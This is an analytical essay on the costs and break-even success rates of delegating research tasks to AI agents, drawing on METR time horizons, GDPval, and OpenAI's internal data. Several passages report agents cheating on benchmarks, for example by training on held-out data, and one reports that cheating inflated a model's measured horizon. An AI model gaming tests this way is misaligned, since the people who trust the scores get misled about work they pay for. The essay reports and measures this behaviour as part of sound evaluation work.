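GPT-5 had a win rate (w) of 39% and cost about 76 cents a task to run, 474 times less than the professional. Adding $86 for review and 61% of the professional's $361 for rework brings the total to $307, only 1.18 times cheaper than the professional working alone. If the professional instead keeps retrying the model until a result is good enough, the cost is (model cost + review cost) / w, or about $222. The older GPT-4o was 5,172 times cheaper to run than the professional, but its win rate was 12.5%, about half the rate needed for the savings to cover the cost of review. Using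 it once therefore made the work more expensive than having the professional do it alone, and retrying raised the cost further.

These models are long out of date, but review time limits the savings from better ones. If experts still spent $86 reviewing each result, a free model that always succeeded would make the work only 4.2 times cheaper. GPT-5's users would have saved less than a dollar per task if its tokens had been free.

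The estimate for retries could be too high or too low. Patwardhan and colleagues thought it overstated the model's cost, since an expert would correct the instructions after a failure and read faster the second time. But the tasks left after a failure are also the harder ones, which would raise the cost. The estimate also omits the cost of reviewing human work and of catastrophic mistakes.

The required standard matters more than any of these. A win means beating a professional, but an output that loses can still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker. If everything except the bad and catastrophic outputs was usable, GPT-5's success rate was about 82%, and a usable result cost $105 instead of $222.

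Newer models' work still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

GDPval also reports that two experts grading the same pair of outputs agreed 71% of the time. If each pair had a right answer and the graders made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 82% of the time. If a reviewer accepted 82% of the example agent's good work and 18% of its bad work, 18% of accepted results would be wrong on 10-hour tasks and 41% on 40-hour tasks, far more than with the check assumed above. This is only a rough guide, because choosing the better of two reports is partly a matter of taste, while a research result is often plainly right or wrong.

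A small drop in agreement between graders can mean a considerable drop in the quality of the work they accept. An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. By the same reasoning, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time, and 53% of the 40-hour results it accepted would be wrong.

### Results that a test can settle

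Some research ends in a number that a program can compute, such as how fast a model trains or how well it predicts text. Checking the result costs almost nothing, and agents do well on such work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark in which one AI model designs experiments for eight machine-learning problems and a second model writes and runs the code. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a GPU widely used for AI research, and a program scores the result on data that the first model never sees. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run.

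The test is expensive to make. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building each task took 30 hours on average, which would cost $4,500 at $150 an hour. Writing such a test for a single 10-hour task would cost three times as much as having a human do it. But the example agent's checks cost $600 per finished 10-hour task, so a test that replaced them entirely would pay for itself after eight similar tasks.

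Agents can also pass a test by cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission for rule-breaking and confirmed its findings by hand. The most common violation, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions, was training on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models it examined, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

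Cheating had a much larger effect when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is far outside the range METR can measure reliably. Still, with a slope of 0.6, the two horizons correspond to success rates of 53% and 95% on 10-hour tasks. At those rates, about 44% of the runs that passed the tests would have involved cheating, and a lab that trusted the tests would have paid for all of them.

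A result that passes its tests without cheating may still need work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with manual review of the whole result, using 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions, and none was good enough to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

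The reviewers estimated that the four passing submissions needed 26 minutes of repair on average, a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers spent on a typical issue. At $150 an hour, a maintainer's 1.3 hours cost $195. If an attempt costs a tenth of that and running the tests is free, a submission that passes costs $51 at a 38% success rate. The repair adds $65, so the finished work costs $116, which is more than twice the $51 for a passing submission but less than the $195 for a maintainer.

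Some failed attempts can also be repaired. METR's averages imply that fixing a submission that failed the tests would take about 48 minutes, less than starting again. The basic identity gives a failed attempt no value, so it overstates the cost of work that someone can easily fix. However, the repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and they may not include the time needed to find the faults.

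The sample is small and the model is old. The two projects also have stricter rules on style and documentation than most research code, much of which a lab runs once and discards. The study still matters for reading a success curve, because METR scores most of its time-horizon tasks automatically. A 50% horizon of 10 hours means that half the attempts at 10-hour tasks pass the scoring. If a lab needs code that others can build on, it should use a lower success rate or add the cost of repairs.

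Benchmarks can settle some questions in AI safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery, using public benchmarks to score each method. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Because the agents had worked to improve the benchmark scores, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on larger models. The agents' benchmarks could screen many ideas cheaply, and only the best ones needed the more expensive tests.

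### Results that need judgment or a new experiment

No benchmark can show in advance whether a research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this kind of judgment in place of people. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

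No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A check that accepted 60% of good work and 40% of bad work would barely help the example agent. On 10-hour tasks, 40% of accepted results would be wrong, compared with 50% without a check.

Some of the models' errors look correctable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

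The human judgments were expensive and not very consistent. Four researchers judged each proposal and spent about 10 minutes each, including discussion, which comes to $100 per proposal at $150 an hour. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion if the researcher was strongly confident, and to 77% once the benchmark included only pairs with a wide gap in scores. Because the 77% applies to easy cases, a lab that relied on one researcher's quick reading of every proposal should expect much lower agreement. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More reading time might improve the judgments, but it would raise the cost of checking.

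For many results, even a careful expert can't tell from reading whether they are true, so the lab has to run the experiment again. In the NanoGPT contest, a training run lasts about two minutes, so 40 reruns for each claimed speedup took little more than an hour on one machine. If a run took a day, the same check would take that machine 40 days.

The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the random variation between runs. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs, so small improvements are the most expensive to confirm. When checking means repeating runs, most of its cost is computing, so cheaper GPU time lowers the price of the finished result by making the check cheaper, which it can't do when a person checks by reading.

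## Which success threshold to use

METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success. A lab using the example agent would delegate tasks of up to 10 hours under the 50% threshold, but only up to 2 hours under the 80% threshold. The agent's costs imply a break-even success rate of 30%, which is lower than both thresholds because it assumes that failures do no damage. If failures do damage, the lab should require a higher success rate, and it can calculate how much higher.

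### The break-even success rate

Every cost here is a multiple of what a human would charge for the task. Let c be the cost of one attempt and its check, and let d be the failure cost, which is the further damage a failure does. For the example agent, c is 0.3. A human charges $1,500 for a 10-hour task, so a d of 0.4 means that each failure does $600 of damage, perhaps by leaving a colleague idle for four hours.

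Suppose the lab lets the agent try once and gives the task to a researcher if it fails. The lab always pays c. With probability 1 − p, it also pays for the damage and the researcher, so the expected cost is

c + (1 − p)(1 + d)

Delegating pays if this is less than 1, the price of giving the task to a researcher from the start. Rearranging gives

p > (c + d) / (1 + d)

Now suppose the lab keeps retrying until the agent succeeds, and the tries are independent. It needs 1/p attempts on average, of which 1/p − 1 fail, so the expected cost is

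c/p + d(1/p − 1)

Requiring this to be less than 1 and multiplying by p gives c + d − dp < p, which is the same condition. The two policies agree because, at the break-even rate, finishing a failed task with more tries costs as much as finishing it with a researcher. If failed tasks tend to be the hard ones, only the calculation with a researcher still holds, since it doesn't depend on a second try.

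| Failure cost (d) | Damage on a 10-hour task | Break-even success rate | Longest task worth giving the example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 30% | 27 hours |
| 0.4 | $600 | 50% | 10 hours |
| 2.5 | $3,750 | 80% | 2 hours |
| 6 | $9,000 | 90% | 47 minutes |
| 34 | $51,000 | 98% | 7 minutes |

Choosing between the 50% and the 80% horizon therefore means choosing an assumption about how much time a failure wastes. A lab that uses the 50% horizon as its limit assumes that a failed 10-hour task wastes about four hours of someone's time, while a lab that uses the 80% horizon assumes it wastes 25 hours.

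The price of an attempt, c, matters less as failures do more damage. Cutting c from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the break-even success rate from 30% to 10% if failures do no damage (d = 0), but only from 80% to 74% if d is 2.5.

The table assumes that damage grows in proportion to task length, but an agent can overwrite a shared dataset during a half-hour task as easily as during a 10-hour one. If every failure costs $600, d is 0.4 on a 10-hour task, 2 on a 2-hour task and 8 on a 30-minute task. The example agent succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 93% of 30-minute tasks, only slightly above the break-even rates of 77% and 92%, so it saves little despite being fairly reliable. With retries, a finished 2-hour task costs about $261, compared with $300 for a human and $112 if failures did no damage.

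### Damage, salvage and human mistakes

The expensive failures are the ones the check misses, since those it catches often cause little more than a delay. If a check accepts 10% of bad work and the failures it catches do no harm, d is a tenth of the damage from a wrong result that someone uses. On a 10-hour task, such a result would have to cost the lab $6,000 to justify a 50% threshold and $37,500 to justify an 80% threshold.

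A failed attempt can also be worth something. If it leaves behind code or notes that save the researcher a fraction s of the work, the researcher's part costs 1 − s instead of 1. With no other damage, the condition becomes

p > (c − s) / (1 − s)

If a failed attempt saves the researcher a fifth of the work, the threshold falls from 30% to about 13%, and the longest task worth delegating rises from 27 hours to 95. On a 40-hour task, trying the agent first would cost about $5,490 on average, compared with $6,410 if failed attempts saved no work and $6,000 for a human alone. If the partial work is worth as much as the attempt and the check cost, trying the agent first saves money at any success rate above zero. These figures apply only if a researcher takes over after a failure, because a fresh retry discards the partial work.

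How much work a lab can salvage from a failed attempt is uncertain. In METR's small 2025 review of agent-written code, starting from a failed submission would have saved almost 40% of the work. But in its January note, METR predicts that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Failures could then become more expensive as the horizon lengthens, and doubling the horizon would not double the amount of work a lab can automate.

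The break-even formula also assumes that the human never fails. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, drop this assumption when they compare an agent with a chatbot. Their required success rate is the chatbot's own rate plus the agent's extra time and friction costs divided by the failure cost. The same idea works for a researcher. Suppose a researcher's attempt succeeds with probability r, and a failed one does the same damage as the agent's and has to be repeated. The condition for delegating becomes

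p > r × (c + d) / (1 + d)

If researchers succeed 90% of the time, an 80% threshold falls to 72% and a 98% threshold falls to 88%. The lab never needs an agent more reliable than the person it replaces, however much damage failures do.

METR's data can't supply a realistic value of r. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an explainer from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, reports that the people who attempted METR's tasks had a time horizon of only about an hour by METR's definition. The group attributes this to people's unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. METR researcher David Rein adds in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people got bored, some lacked experience with a particular tool, and some may have quit early for tasks where they were more likely to earn a bonus. A lab's own staff, working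 on problems they know and care about, should fail much less often.

### When the 50% horizon fits

The 50% horizon is the best-measured point on the success curve. METR fits two numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon and the slope, and the 80% horizon depends on both. In the January note, METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and warns that it isn't an independent measurement. Because one simple curve has to fit all the results, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. If such gains raised the example agent's 50% horizon from 10 hours to 12 and flattened its slope from 0.6 to 0.5, its 80% horizon would fall from 2 hours to 1 hour 45 minutes, even if it did no worse on short tasks.

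A more flexible curve could fit the top and bottom separately. METR recommends one to anyone with a large enough benchmark, but its own has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that readers could easily understand.

Estimates of the 50% horizon can also be wrong. In March, METR reported that it had corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For the example agent, a 20% cut would lower the success rate on 10-hour tasks from 50% to 45%. That drop is small compared with the 30 points between the two published thresholds.

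A 50% failure rate is acceptable when a test quickly identifies the failures and nothing depends on the result until it passes. Much experimental code meets both conditions. When d is close to zero, even the 50% threshold is too cautious for the example agent.

The gap between thresholds can be especially wide for such work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks (a working year is about 2,000 hours), but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The example agent's 50% horizon is only about 13 times its 90% horizon, so the forecast implies a much flatter curve. If the forecast is right, a lab with good tests could delegate enormous projects, while one that needed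 90% reliability could delegate tasks of a few days at most.

### Costlier failures and the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon is the better guide when other people build on the result before anyone can be sure of it. An error in a data pipeline, for instance, can spoil every experiment that uses the data. On a 10-hour task, 25 hours of wasted work puts the break-even rate at 80%. A team of five could lose that much in less than a working day.

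Setting the threshold too low also costs more than setting it too high. Suppose a lab gives the agent one try at each 10-hour task before a researcher takes over. If failures do no damage, a lab that insists on 80% success misses out on saving $300 per task. If d is 2.5, a lab that accepts 50% pays an average of $3,075 per task for work that a researcher would do for $1,500, a loss of $1,575.

A lab that doesn't know its failure cost, d, should use the average of the possible values, because the expected cost rises in proportion to d. If d is equally likely to be 0 or 2.5, the average is 1.25 and the break-even rate is 69%, which is closer to the 80% for d = 2.5 than to the 30% for d = 0. Rare disasters can also raise the average substantially. If one failure in a hundred does $375,000 of damage and the rest do none, the average is $3,750, which puts the threshold for a 10-hour task at 80%.

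The 80% threshold is a convenient choice for a lab whose break-even rate is 70% or 85%, because it is the highest success rate at which METR publishes a horizon, but it is not a natural boundary. METR has no firm rule for when delegation becomes useful. On the AXRP podcast, Rein suggested that labs might efficiently delegate weeks of work at a horizon of roughly 40 hours. He had become less confident of this after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%. The developers misjudged how the tools affected their speed, so a lab that guesses its costs from its staff's impressions could also misjudge its break-even rate.

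### Unchecked chains and very high reliability

An 80% success rate is far too low if nobody checks the work between steps. Suppose a project consists of ten 2-hour tasks, each of which uses the result of the one before. The example agent gets each task right 80% of the time, so it gets all ten right only 11% of the time. Each try at the project costs $900 ($300 for the ten attempts and $600 to check the finished project), so a correct project costs about $8,400 on average. A human would charge $3,000. If someone checks each step and the agent repeats any that fail, the project costs $1,125 on average, not counting handoffs.

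For n unchecked steps to all succeed with probability q, each must succeed with probability q^(1/n). If failures do no damage (d = 0), the ten-step project needs a 30% chance of success overall, or 89% at each step. If d is 2.5, it needs 80% overall, or 98% at each step. Even modest damage from failure can therefore require very high reliability at each step when errors build up undetected.

Adams took this argument further in a forum post urging METR to test for 99.9% success. Adams compared research to self-driving, where engineers have more or less solved every component but the combination still isn't robust, and argued that fully automating research will need "nines of reliability". An agent with a 99.9% chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing about 690 steps in a row. That falls to 69 steps at 99% and three at 80%. When the best systems had 50% horizons of about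 an hour, many much shorter real tasks still needed people, and Epoch AI also cites reliability as one reason.

Multiplying probabilities overstates the chance of failure when one agent does the whole project and can go back to fix an early mistake. The example agent has a 35% chance of completing a single 20-hour task, whereas multiplying gives 11%. Multiplying is more accurate when separate agents pass work along without reviewing it, or when a mistake is irreversible. For most research, adding checks is cheaper than waiting for an agent that is right 98% of the time.

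Where checks are impossible, a lab would want to know the agent's 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score is only just enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing for a 99.9% success rate would take about 3,000 tasks. In March, METR's whole suite had only about 230 tasks across all lengths.

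The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfairly scored, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero. The tasks would need to be varied and realistic too, since a narrow set could miss the kind of problem that makes the agent fail in real use. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the two it measures. Even if that is right, a lab can't work out how long those horizons are today from their growth rate alone.

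### The thresholds forecasters use

The best-known forecasts built on time horizons use an 80% threshold, but for reasons that have little to do with the cost of failure. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

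Lifland and Jurkovic called the 80% figure highly uncertain. They argued that an AI with the same balance of skills as human researchers would need a threshold somewhat below 50%. METR sets task lengths from successful human attempts only, which makes the lengths too short, so equally skilled people would finish within the listed time on fewer than half of their attempts. AIs in 2025 had much more uneven skills than people. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI that solved 40% of tasks within a human's time and budget would solve only 45% to 50% given ten times as long, because many of the remaining tasks were beyond its abilities. They thought the threshold for such an AI might have to be over 90%. They expected a superhuman coder to have fewer gaps, so they settled on 80%, which also let them use METR's published data.

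The forecasters' 80% threshold therefore measures coverage, the share of tasks an AI can do. To replace every programmer at a company, an AI has to be able to do nearly all of their tasks, however little its failures cost. A lab deciding whether to delegate one kind of task can give the rest to people, so it has no reason to adopt the 80% threshold.

AI Futures Project's later forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), also uses only 80% horizons. It predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than one of the AI 2027 models had predicted. Slower growth than expected in the 80% horizon accounted for 0.6 years of that delay. The group acknowledged leaving out Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% result. One of the forecasters wondered whether fully automating coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds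 up programmers, but there was no good data.

### Why equal growth rates don't settle the question

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the choice of horizon doesn't matter, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If every agent's curve has the same slope, the ratio between its horizons is fixed and they have to grow together.

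For long-range forecasts, the growth rate matters more than the threshold. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic, starting from a horizon one-fifth as long would add about 1.4 years. Other uncertainties are much larger. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's was 10 years, about 80 times Jurkovic's central estimate of a month and a half.

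Even so, the choice of threshold can affect a forecast, as it did when Opus 4.5 did well at 50% while progress at 80% lagged behind expectations. The choice also matters to a lab that has to price work now, even if both horizons are growing at the same rate. If a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, the lab's decision about any task between those lengths depends on which threshold it uses. The kind of work can matter even more than the threshold. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

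If the agent's time horizon grows at a constant rate, the threshold determines how long a lab should wait before delegating. If failures do no damage, the example agent is already worth using on 10-hour tasks. If d is 2.5, its 50% horizon would first have to grow to about 50 hours, which would take roughly eight months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

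## Success rates and costs measured inside AI labs

Much of the work inside an AI lab lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of a benchmark task, so agents may succeed at it less often than a benchmark curve predicts. In 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them and how much computing the agents use.

### How OpenAI judged its agents

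OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (post, 6 September 2026) covers everyone in the company's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each delegated task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

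Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the agent's successful 4–8 hour tasks. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days' work under human direction. The cost of the work includes the time people spend directing the system.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November, used a revised method and reported how often agents succeeded without intervention. The rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The costs assume the example agent's prices, which are 10% of the human price for an attempt and 20% for a check.

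| Task length | Success in March | Success in October | Cost per human-hour, March | Cost per human-hour, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | $196 | $98 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | $346 | $129 |

At these prices, delegating either kind of task would have cost more than paying a human $150 an hour in March and less in October. The October success rates are above 30%, the break-even rate if failures are harmless, but below 50%, the break-even rate if each failure does damage worth 40% of the human price. Whether these tasks were worth delegating in October therefore depends on how much failures cost OpenAI.

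Success varied even more by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. At the same prices, an hour of finished work would cost $57 for monitoring and $180 for code. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which would explain part of the difference.

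A high success rate may still be too low for monitoring, because a missed fault can be expensive. At 79% success, delegating saves money only if the average failure costs less than 2.3 times the human price, or about $1,050 for a three-hour job. A missed fault that wastes the time of 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each costs that much in about half an hour.

Udinmwen (2026) says in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents fail at 75% of tasks involving inference code. That overstates the failures, because the 75% can include tasks that agents finished with some help. Help can change the cost a lot. Suppose a lab gives an agent one try at a 6-hour task that a human would do for $900, and the attempt and check cost $270. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and a researcher does the whole task when it fails, the average total is $855, a saving of only 5%.

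Now suppose the researcher spends half an hour helping whenever the agent gets stuck, and this rescues another 35% of the tasks. The help costs $49 on average and the cost of the researcher's full-length work falls to $270, which brings the total to $589, a saving of 35%. OpenAI found in September that most successes on 4–8 hour tasks involved an intervention, so a rescue rate of this size is plausible, but the actual rate and the time per intervention are unknown.

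### Agent spending and researchers' pay

OpenAI values its internal agent use at API list prices, the prices outside developers pay. The October spending figures come from EconoTimes, and the October runtime figure comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Agent use | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
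| 90th-percentile researcher, per day | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

At $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 for an 8-hour day. In about two months, the median researcher's agents went from costing half that to costing twice that. OpenAI's researchers may well cost more than $150 an hour, and at $300 an hour they would cost as much as the agents did in October. List prices probably exceed what OpenAI pays to run its own models. But if OpenAI is short of chips, every token its researchers use is one it can't sell, so the list price is a reasonable measure of the cost.

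Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more work. OpenAI said the rise could reflect a switch to more expensive models or changes in how the models and their scaffolds behave. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read OpenAI's September chart as showing median use of about $150 a day in June and early July, then a steep climb to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

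Calculating an effective labor rate from these totals requires knowing how much work the agents finished. Suppose the median researcher also spends two hours a day instructing agents and checking their results, which brings the daily cost to $2,700. Each human-hour of finished work then costs $270 if the agents finish 10 a day, or about $68 if they finish 40. The cost matches the human rate at 18 human-hours a day.

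Runtime is a poor measure of finished work. An average of 5.7 agent workdays is about 46 hours of running time. The agents could have finished much less than 46 hours of human work, because the running time includes failed attempts, or considerably more, because agents are usually faster than people at tasks they complete.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing. At $150 an hour, a team of ten that lost four people would save $4,800 a day, or $800 for each of the six who remain. That is a third of the $2,400 that the median researcher's agents use. By these answers, the agents would be worth their full list price only if researchers cost about $450 an hour. However, nobody had to make this trade, and people may find it hard to imagine how a smaller team would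 work.

### An 80% horizon of 12 minutes

Naam's case against benchmark extrapolations rests on OpenAI's data and similar data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on internal work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, into METR horizons. This gives 80% horizons of between six and seven hours for the companies' own models, 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier as a whole on 1 September, it gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 110 times too high for both companies.

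OpenAI's published success rates give a similar result. They are 46% and 35% for two bands of task length, whose geometric midpoints are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through those two points has an 80% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 80%) of 16 minutes.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

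Naam also argues that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasts predict. On these curves, that is true only of the 80% horizon, which would take about 19 months to double. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, between METR's original trend of seven months and its recent one of 3.6. The faster growth is visible even without fitting a curve, because agents succeeded more often on 4–8 hour tasks in October than on 2–4 hour tasks in March. The task length they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

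The 80% horizon is also much less certain, because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on 4–8 hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case.

The first of three objections that Naam's article considers is that ECI may be a poor index for this purpose. A better index would be unlikely to remove the gap, because METR's benchmark gives a similar gap without using ECI. GPT-6 Astra's results on that benchmark imply an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, 40 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI's internal work.

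Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but that can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because each gap compares one company's internal results with benchmark estimates for that company's own models. Such a lead could explain why the frontier's 26.7-hour horizon is so much longer than the horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models.

Anthropic's agents might still do better on internal work, but Naam criticizes the company for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Leading a task means completing most of it under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic in October, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative.

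### When some tasks are impossible

The remaining objection is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to analyze data that no longer exists, or to find a speedup that the hardware doesn't allow. An agent will fail at such a task however short it is, so if a fifth of all tasks are impossible, the success rate can't exceed 80% at any length.

Let L be this ceiling, the share of tasks that are possible, and let h be the agent's 50% horizon on those tasks. The success curve becomes

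success probability = L / (1 + (t/h)^(slope/0.693))

and the horizon at a success rate q is

horizon at q = h × ((L − q) / q)^(0.693/slope)

The table applies this to the example agent, which has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on tasks that are possible.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 8.9 hours | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
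| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 6.0 hours | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

If 18% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by 40% and the 80% horizon by 93%. The 80% horizon falls more because a logistic curve is nearly flat at the top. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 59% of the others to reach 50% overall, and at 94% of them to reach 80%. The example agent is 94% reliable only on tasks of up to 24 minutes.

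A ceiling on success rates could explain a good part of Naam's gap. If the slope on possible tasks is 0.6, OpenAI's October rates fit a ceiling of 74% and a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours on those tasks. The 80% horizon on the same tasks is then about an hour, which is five times Naam's estimate but only an eighth of the 8 hours that GPT-6 Astra's benchmark result implies.

March's rates fit this explanation badly because they fall too steeply between the two length bands to match a slope of 0.6, with or without a ceiling. If impossible tasks explain the flatter curve in October, researchers must have started delegating many more of them after March. They may have done so as agents improved and requests became more ambitious, but OpenAI's figures don't separate impossible tasks from possible ones the agent failed.

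Researchers also waste time on impossible tasks. If a fifth of tasks are impossible and people spend the full estimated time on them before giving up, an hour of finished human work costs $187.50 instead of $150. A comparison that counts these tasks as failures for the agent should also include them in the human cost.

The success rate on the task at hand matters more than the 12-minute horizon when deciding what to delegate, unless failures are costly enough to require 80% reliability. OpenAI's researchers evidently give agents tasks of four to eight hours even though the agents have a 35% chance of succeeding without help, which suggests that the researchers find many failures cost little or are partly useful. This doesn't prove that delegating saves money, because researchers may not pay for the tokens from their own budgets.

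### How the choice of tasks affects the results

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rates depend on their choices. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 45%. If they shift to four routine tasks for every unusual one, it rises to 60% without any change in the agent. OpenAI similarly warned that its own figures reflect both better models and changes in what researchers delegate.

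This selection could also make progress look slower than it is if researchers give better agents harder work. OpenAI's September post describes a shift toward longer and higher-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

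The measured success rate is the right one for estimating the cost of tasks a lab already delegates, even though researchers selected those tasks. It is too high for tasks that researchers have kept for themselves because they expect an agent to fail. If a lab doubles the amount it delegates, the additional tasks will therefore probably cost more than the current ones.

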